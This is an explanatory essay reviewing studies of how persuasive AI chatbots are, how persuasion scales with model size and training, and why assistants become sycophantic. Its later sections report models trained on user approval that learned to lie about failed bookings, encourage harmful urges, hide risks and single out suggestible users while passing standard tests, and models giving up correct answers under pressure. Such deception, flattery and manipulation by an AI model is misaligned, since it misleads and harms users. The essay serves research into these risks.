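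Confident language is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words like "completely" and "totally" more often than people did, and that messages with more of these words were more persuasive. In the contest with experts, however, the models used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for them did not shrink the models' lead. Confidence may help more in a quick quiz, where the listener needs to know whom to believe, than in a policy discussion.

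The older debate experiment partly fits the claim-density account. Salvi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than its human opponents, and without personal data it was not clearly more persuasive than they were. But with the data, GPT-4 did beat them, despite the same length limit. Either the data helped, which the corrected analysis cannot confirm, or GPT-4 had some other advantage that the experiment was too small to isolate.

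If models persuade better than people because they deliver information so quickly, they may not need to understand the listener especially well. Moore, Cooper and colleagues tested this with a game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). A persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things the target may care about, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but will choose a different one if it learns everything, so the persuader has to work out which facts to reveal and which to withhold.

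In Moore and colleagues' first experiment, the target was a bot that responded only to relevant information, so charm and rhetoric had no effect. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, excelled when it could see what the bot knew and wanted. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, whereas human persuaders did moderately well either way. The researchers then replaced the bot with people, some of whom played an assigned role while others acted on their real opinions. Here o3 outperformed the human persuaders, although the difference was statistically significant only when the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences.

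So a model can be more persuasive than people while being worse at finding out what a listener thinks. This weakens one part of the case for premise 2, that a more intelligent system would be more persuasive because it could model its listener better. But a newer model that was good at the hidden version of the game might combine that skill with presenting many facts, and become more persuasive than either would make it alone.

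### Whether the claims have to be true

False claims seem to have persuaded people about as well as true ones. The number of all claims predicted persuasion better (R² of 0.89) than the number of accurate claims alone (0.75). Participants also had little idea which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims, like accurate ones, were associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

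Accuracy varied widely among the models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so the models did not necessarily win by lying. But if a developer built a careless or dishonest persuader, its listeners would probably not notice during a conversation, which is evidence for premise 4.

Whether persuading people with many claims counts as manipulation depends on why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible explanations, which their data cannot distinguish. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The first two are ordinary persuasion, provided that the claims are true. The third bypasses people's judgement, and someone who later learned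 that the number of arguments had persuaded them would have reason to feel cheated.

The psychologist Tom Stafford is hopeful. In *Language models are persuasive*, he argues that models change minds with evidence and argument, as people do, and not with words that have special power. He compares them to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years without gaining the power to persuade anyone of anything. He expects people to stop trusting models if they become unreliable. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes his response to the newer results, that an arguer who depends on facts is limited to what one can reasonably claim about reality.

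Stafford is right that nothing in these experiments looks like hypnosis, but his confidence that reality will limit the persuaders is harder to accept, because invented facts worked about as well as real ones. Some people in the quiz experiment did withdraw their trust, but they were the ones who already felt sure of the right answer. Someone hearing about a housing bill for the first time has no such knowledge to check a statistic against, and may not find out for months, if ever, that it was wrong.

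### Getting people to give money

The fourth experiment used donations to measure persuasion, because changing a rating on a screen costs a participant nothing. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Such facts had worked well in earlier experiments on political action, including petition signing, but packing in as much information as possible had not.

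Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or 6.6 pence per person, and Claude increased them by 21.3 points. Claude raised both the share of people who gave and the average gift among those who gave. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7 points, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The estimate that Claude was more than three times as effective is much less certain, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

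Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, and found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. They may have given these ratings just because they felt convinced overall. Still, the ratings are evidence against the idea that people prefer human warmth and only tolerate the AI's facts, at least in typed conversations.

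Giving away part of an unexpected pound is still a small decision. People might be much harder to persuade if they had to give by monthly direct debit from their own account, and nobody in this experiment had to act against their interests.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations that could be followed up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

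About four and a half months after the original conversation, participants received another £1 bonus and the same choice. The earlier effect on donations had disappeared, with neither Claude nor the canvassers making a detectable difference to how much participants gave.

By the follow-up, most of a year later, roughly 85% of the AI's effect on opinions had gone, so one conversation did little to change people's politics in the long run. But some of the effect of a 14-minute chat remained, which is hard to explain if participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The AI's effect also lasted at least as well as the human one. Opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster than considered ones, so this persistence is weak evidence against the suspicion that long, rapid messages worked by overwhelming people.

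Neither reading covers an assistant that someone uses every day, because the participants had one conversation on an issue and then went back to their lives for months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or even increase the effect.

### How far the results reach

All of these conversations took place in text. This favours a system that can write 300 words in a second, and it means canvassers can't use their voice, facial expressions or timing. People can also speak much faster than they can type. It's not obvious, though, that people would catch up if they could speak. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled listening over video added nothing. Models can also speak, so a fair test would compare people speaking with a talking AI.

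The chat's rules also slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. The ban on pasting kept them from using AI-written answers, but a real campaign office would have a file of good answers ready. With such a file, people might have made more claims per minute and narrowed the gap. They would then have been persuading more like the AI, by delivering text they had not composed on the spot.

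The participants were volunteers, paid about £12 an hour, who gave a persuader their attention for 15 minutes. In his response to the results, Stafford doubts that most people give opposing views that much sincere attention in daily life. The models' lead held in 45 of 49 subgroups, but all the participants were people willing to have such conversations.

Finally, the human persuaders were strangers to the participants. Messages from friends can be unusually effective, so an AI system that is more persuasive than an unknown canvasser might still be less persuasive than a friend or relative. The AI also lacked the familiarity that an everyday assistant builds up with a user.

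### Better than the best humans, but not irresistible

For text conversations with strangers, the contest with experts comes close to settling premise 1. The people tested were skilled and prepared and had money at stake, and none was demonstrably better than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither politicians nor experienced salespeople, and perhaps a great trial lawyer or politician would do better than a debating champion.

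Outperforming experts does not show that AI systems can change opinions by much, because the experts were not very persuasive. Professional canvassers shifted opinions by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, so a system can be nearly twice as persuasive and still leave most people close to where they started. Just over half of those who opposed the assigned side still did not support it after talking with the AI. In the quiz, Claude persuaded people to choose the wrong answer less than half the time.

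The way the models outperformed people also suggests a limit. If each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 points, a model would have to triple its claims again, to well over 100 in a conversation, to gain another 4 points this way. At the models' usual number of words per claim, six messages would total more than 5,000 words. Reading them at a typical 240 words a minute would take over 20 minutes, in a conversation that normally lasts 14. A model could make each claim in fewer words, but at some point people would stop reading. This is a rough extrapolation from averages, and it assumes that the claims are what persuades people.

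A more persuasive system would therefore probably have to rely on something other than volume, such as choosing the few facts that matter to a particular listener or earning the listener's trust over many conversations. These experiments gave the models little opportunity to do either.

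## Do more capable models persuade better?

More capable models do persuade better, to some extent. When researchers give models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones persuade somewhat better. But a change in post-training alone can affect persuasiveness more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Premise 2, that whatever makes a system more capable in general also makes it more persuasive, therefore has only modest support. Most of the evidence is also about size, which is not quite the same as capability.

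### Single messages

An early test suggested that a model's size made little difference to how persuasive it was. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues and measured the messages' effect on 25,982 people. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with only 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), though each probably had at least 40 times as many.

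The researchers also scored the messages on whether they were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for these scores, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The larger models seem to have done better mainly because the smallest ones sometimes failed to produce an argument. The best models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to level off soon. These results are weak evidence about conversation, where a model also has to answer objections.

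### Nineteen models in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments on conversations with AI, covering 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and 36 to 42% of its immediate effect remained a month later.

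The researchers measured a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the first stage of training. This is roughly

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. The smallest model had half a billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²¹ operations. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, used an estimated 64,000 times as much. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the results well:

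persuasive effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here b is the number of percentage points gained each time compute grows tenfold.

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models in the analysis | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Models with identical post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

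The middle row is the fairest test of size because the researchers trained all of its models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the same 100,000 example conversations, so differences in post-training could not explain the results. Developers post-trained their own models in different and mostly secret ways, and those models showed no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although the two versions are thought to be the same size.

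### Three meanings of "more intelligent"

The argument that more intelligent models will be better at manipulation conflates model size, general capability and training for persuasion. Post-training can make a model more capable without making it larger, by improving how well it reasons and follows instructions. Training can also make a model more persuasive without making it better at mathematics.

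The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that persuasiveness depends on more than model size, but it doesn't show that capability is unimportant. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's changes made the model better at most things, including persuasion, which would support premise 2, or just made it more inclined to state many facts.

The better evidence for premise 2 is the 1.83-point gain under identical post-training. Nobody had trained those models to persuade, but the larger ones were still more persuasive. They also made a higher proportion of accurate claims, as one would expect if they were more capable in general. But a gain of less than 2 points is small for a tenfold increase in compute.

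### Training a model to persuade

*Levers* also tested training aimed directly at persuasion. The more successful method used a reward model, which normally scores replies by how much people approve of them. This one scored them by how much they would change someone's mind. It worked in four steps:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o in which people had rated their opinion before and after.
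2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to some point and predict how far the person's opinion would move.
3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

The persuading model itself does not change. It gains only from the kind of search described earlier.

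The method added 2.3 points on average to the downloadable models. It raised an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The small model could evidently write persuasive replies some of the time, and the reward model picked them out.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), lead researcher Kobi Hackenburg concludes that very small, widely available models can match huge proprietary ones in persuasiveness. That is true of the small model's replies, but the reward model that selected them was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was not small. The experiment leaves open whether a reward model small enough to run on a laptop would select replies as well.

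Developers' own models gained only about 0.6 points from the same method, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The researchers also drew each set of candidates from a single persuasive strategy, so a system that could choose between strategies as well might gain more.

Training models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect on persuasion (0.26 points), though it made the models more accurate.

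Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found the opposite with written texts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama first on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasively, then on persuasive arguments to imitate, and finally on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments. Among 835 Americans who read the resulting texts, the second stage increased the average change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations, while the third added almost nothing. Texts by the much larger GPT-4 changed opinions no more than neutral texts did.

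Imitation can work, but how much it helps may depend on the starting model. The models in *Levers* could already hold a decent conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites. They did not test the original Llama, so some of the improvement may have been recovery from that training.

### Instructions, personal data and facts

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. *Levers* compared eight prompts, including a basic one that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic prompt: appealing to the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views before arguing.

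Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive, with an average gain of 0.43 points and no version gaining more than 1 point. In the simplest version, the model saw the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In others, the researchers trained the persuading model or the reward model with further details, such as age, party and trust in AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that research on this question conflicts, since an earlier study found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

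The 0.43 points measure only what a short file of personal details adds to a nine-minute chat, not the effect of tailoring in general. A model without the file could still read what people wrote and respond to it. An assistant that remembers a year of conversations with Ana would know far more about her than her age and party.

Claim density mattered most. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and differences in claim density explained 44% of the variation in effects between experimental conditions, or 75% among developers' own models. When the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

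Accuracy fell as a result. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but when that version of GPT-4o was asked for facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Selecting replies with the reward model also lowered accuracy slightly in the downloadable models. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training had an effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

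The false claims may have been a by-product rather than the cause. A large Llama model told to make things up became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A simpler explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

If so, better models should be able to persuade without the errors, and some evidence suggests they can. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave the same fact-heavy prompt to a version of GPT-5.6 and checked its claims the same way. The model made about two claims per message, nearly three times the average in *Levers*, and 95.7% of them were accurate. Greater capability may therefore make persuasion more accurate, though not necessarily more honest.

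### Whether models need to understand the listener

Better models might persuade people by working out what they think, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. But in Moore and colleagues' game, in which a persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others, OpenAI's o3 persuaded people well despite being bad at working out what they thought.

When o3 had to discover what a strictly rational bot knew and wanted, it succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 29% for humans. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, had shown the same weakness, so a general improvement in reasoning had not removed it. o3 asked fewer questions than the humans did and revealed about twice as many facts.

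The same scattershot approach worked on people. With human targets playing assigned roles, o3 won 51% of the games in which it could not see what they knew or wanted. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won only 2% of the time if it had sent the same messages to the rational bot.

People almost never made a choice that served their assigned goals worse than the bot's choice would have, so being easily fooled doesn't explain this result. Unlike the bot, they could tell the persuader what they wanted to know without being asked, and they may have gone along with it when doing so didn't hurt their goals. Each condition had only 35 to 62 usable games, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

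In conversation, then, people do some of the persuader's work for it. A system that can also act might need theory of mind more, since it could change people's beliefs by arranging what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests GPT-5 and five other models on puzzles in which they must make characters in a story believe particular things by moving people and objects between rooms.

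### What a hundred times the compute would add

Based on the line in *Levers*, ten times the compute would add 1.6 points, and a hundred times would add about 3.2. Starting from the 11.8 points of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this would bring the effect to about 13.4 and 15 points, respectively. Even the hundredfold increase would add less than the 3.5 points that separated the two versions of GPT-4o.

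The forecast is much less certain for the models people actually use. For developers' own models, the interval for a tenfold increase ran from −1.18 to 1.85 points. Doubling those figures for a hundredfold increase gives a range from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 3.7.

Another problem is that the line counts only the compute used in the first stage of training, so better post-training could make a model much more capable without moving it further along the line. The tested models were also all chatbots holding one short conversation, so the results can't show the effect of abilities they had no chance to use, such as planning a campaign of persuasion over several months. A system that gained such an ability could be much more persuasive than the line would suggest.

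Persuasiveness could also fall below the forecast if people have firm limits on how much they will change their views. The forecast is reasonable for larger versions of the chatbots of early 2025, but it is unreliable for a superintelligence.

### Newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested how well seven models from 2025 persuaded 19,145 people on two issues, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second of two experiments, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support for the policies by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

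Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that the models in their first experiment were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study with an older Claude model found no significant difference.

The models' ranking fits this conclusion less well. Grok 4 scored about twice as high as o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but it was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments. Claude models came first both times. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive of their six models. Opus 4.6 was newer than most of its rivals, which fits premise 2, but Anthropic's training methods could also explain the pattern.

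Telling models to use facts did not make all of them more persuasive either. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the fact-heavy prompt raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Across the conversations, citing sources and numbers was not clearly associated with changes of opinion. Urging people to take a concrete step was strongly associated with them, though a chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the person has already changed their mind. Claim density is therefore a good explanation of the results in *Levers* and the contest with experts, but it may not hold in general.

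These studies differ too much to establish a steep rise in persuasiveness, even though their headline figures suggest one when arranged by date.

| Study | What people experienced | What the figure measures | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2024 | One short message | Opinion compared with a control group, for a model of average size | 5.8 |
| *Levers*, 2025 | A conversation of about 9 minutes, with varied prompts | Opinion compared with a control group, averaged over all conditions | 9.4 |
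| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | A conversation against the person's own view | Support for a policy compared with a control group | 11.8 to 18.7 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | A conversation of about 14 minutes, with a fact-heavy prompt | Opinion compared with a control group | 13.9 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026 | A conversation on issues chosen because opinions on them had shifted easily before | Change from before to after, with no group that skipped the conversation | 12.6 |

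To find out whether models are becoming more persuasive, researchers would have to test old and new ones in the same experiment, on the same issues and with the same instructions. Differences in design can have a large effect on the results. Grok 4 shifted opinions about tuition by 18.8 points in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, where every chatbot argued for the policy, and by 12.0 points in their second, where chatbots argued against whatever the participant believed. The second estimate is imprecise, but the 6.8-point gap is about twice what *Levers* predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

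## Why do assistants agree with their users, and can that training lead to manipulation?

Assistants agree with their users partly because people often rate agreeable replies highly, and training reinforces highly rated replies. In simulations, training on users' approval has also taught models to lie to users and to manipulate the most suggestible ones. This gives some support to premise 3, that the system, its developer or its user has reason to use persuasive skill against the people the system talks to. Outside the laboratory, there is good evidence that assistants flatter users, but much less that they manipulate them.

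### How ratings become agreement

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. An assistant can agree or correct the mistake. Some raters will prefer the reply that agrees, either because they share the misconception or because a correction seems unfriendly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what such a preference does in training. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training on people's ratings.)

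The reward model scores both replies, and the gap between the scores reflects how often people prefer one to the other:

score gap = ln(share who prefer agreement / share who prefer correction)

If 60% prefer agreement, the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies get one score and all corrections get another,

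odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β × score gap)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. A model that agreed with 30% of such mistakes before training would agree with 39% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 5. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the assistant.

But if most raters prefer the correction, the gap is negative and the same training makes the model less sycophantic. Training also has little agreement to amplify if the model almost never agrees with a particular mistake.

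Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. They had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others.

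### What raters reward

Early research disagreed about whether ratings caused models to agree with users. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models agreed with users' stated opinions even before post-training, and that post-training neither strengthened nor weakened the tendency. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes models that rejected false statements almost every time but tended to endorse the same statements once the user did, so ignorance was not the cause either.

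*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic, using 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer more truthful replies.

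"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their errors probably came more from being persuaded by well-written falsehoods than from enjoying agreement.

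Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that the preference for agreement is weaker than this history suggests. They examined three collections of ratings and asked whether the user deserved agreement. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare models) and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The preference was often strongest when the user was right.

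The preference for agreement was not always harmless, though. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, people on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A weak preference can also have a large effect after training. In Anthropic's data, when one reply was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example above.

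### Causes other than human ratings

Yao and colleagues help explain why the early results conflicted. They tested 13 versions of small open models, from the end of the first stage of training to the finished product, and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. The models learned from raw text to defer to a claim in the question. Even before post-training, a professor's claim influenced their answers more than a claim from an unreliable source did. They learned to back down in conversation later, during post-training. When a user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models without post-training mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often.

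When the user named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained models dropped answers they had been confident in about as readily as answers they had been unsure of. A model that treated the user's objection as evidence would have dropped the unsure answers more readily. Yao and colleagues therefore interpret the behaviour as compliance.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and those for social harmony discouraged contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. Training a small model on criteria like these produced unwarranted agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for criteria that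 emphasised the opposite values. The difference was small, and the researchers had picked the 20 values most likely to produce one. With 20 random values, the effects went in both directions.

An assistant can also become more sycophantic after training ends, when it is given information about the user. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's question. Unwarranted agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

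### How sycophantic current models are

Assistants still usually agree with users on matters of opinion. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a set of questions about language-technology research. When they instructed it to put accuracy before agreement, it agreed 54.8% of the time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compares 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Every model gave more arguments for the option a user was leaning towards than against it.

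Models often answer factual questions correctly at first but abandon the right answer if the user persists. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who raised a new argument at every turn. They counted a collapse only when the model under test asserted the user's error as a general truth.

| Model | False facts: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
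|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8% of questions that the model never answered correctly. Few people would argue for 25 turns about how traffic lights detect cars, so the later columns measure resistance to unusual pressure rather than how often users hear falsehoods. The collapses within five turns are more worrying, because an ordinary disagreement can easily last that long.

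Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning that some of the tested models wrote before replying. In 50 to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model, this reasoning still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

Greater capability has not reliably made models more or less sycophantic. Early studies found more sycophancy in larger models. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse in 17 models. Larger models and those trained to reason resisted users better, although post-training overall made models give in to users more. In *SPINE*, however, a small model trained to reason accepted stereotypes more often (62%) than the version without that training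 (44%).

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, although models became far more capable over that period. Sycophancy does vary between generations of the same company's models. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Anthropic's own audits, cited in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly better than Opus 5's 1.77.

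Greater capability probably does more to reduce agreement with users' factual errors than with their opinions. A model that is nearly certain of a fact seldom agrees with a user who gets it wrong, at least until the user starts arguing, so training has little agreement to amplify. If Ana says that rents should be capped, no amount of knowledge gives the model a single right answer, so how much it agrees with her depends mostly on what its developer rewarded.

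### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed assistant began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

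OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and it does not establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed.

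Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could plausibly encourage agreement more than paid raters' judgments do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a message also rates the reply, since people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it.

Before its release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings and preferences that training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

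By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But a system trained on approval over a longer period can also raise its score by changing the user.

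### When it pays to change the user

Suppose that Ana supports rent caps and gives a thumbs-up to 70% of the replies that agree with her. She doesn't approve of the rest because she also reads critics of rent caps, and the replies don't answer them. An assistant could instead use five replies to persuade her that landlords pay those critics. She finds this odd at first and approves of only about half of the five. Once she believes it, she stops reading the critics and approves of 90% of the replies that agree with her.

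Over n exchanges, the expected number of thumbs-up is:

- agreeing throughout: 0.7 × n
- changing Ana first: 0.5 × 5 + 0.9 × (n − 5)

After five exchanges, agreeing throughout has earned more total approval than changing Ana, by 3.5 to 2.5. The two approaches are level after ten exchanges, and changing Ana is ahead by 16 to 14 after twenty. Training that scores each reply separately would never favour changing her, but training that adds up approval over twenty exchanges would. Training on the total would give the assistant an incentive, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, to influence what Ana believes about other people.

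The incentive would produce the behaviour only if the model used the tactic during training and the training method credited the early replies for approval that came much later.

### Models trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval would produce manipulation. The researchers started with a small version of Meta's Llama that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards replies that users had liked and away from those they had disliked.

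The experiment covered four situations, and Llama learned a different harmful behaviour in each:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed, users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
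- Some users were unsure whether to try something risky. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the dangers.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made most users reward good advice and only a few reward encouragement of their harmful urges. Even when those few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

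Attempts to remove the behaviour sometimes changed its form instead. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often talked people out of making them.

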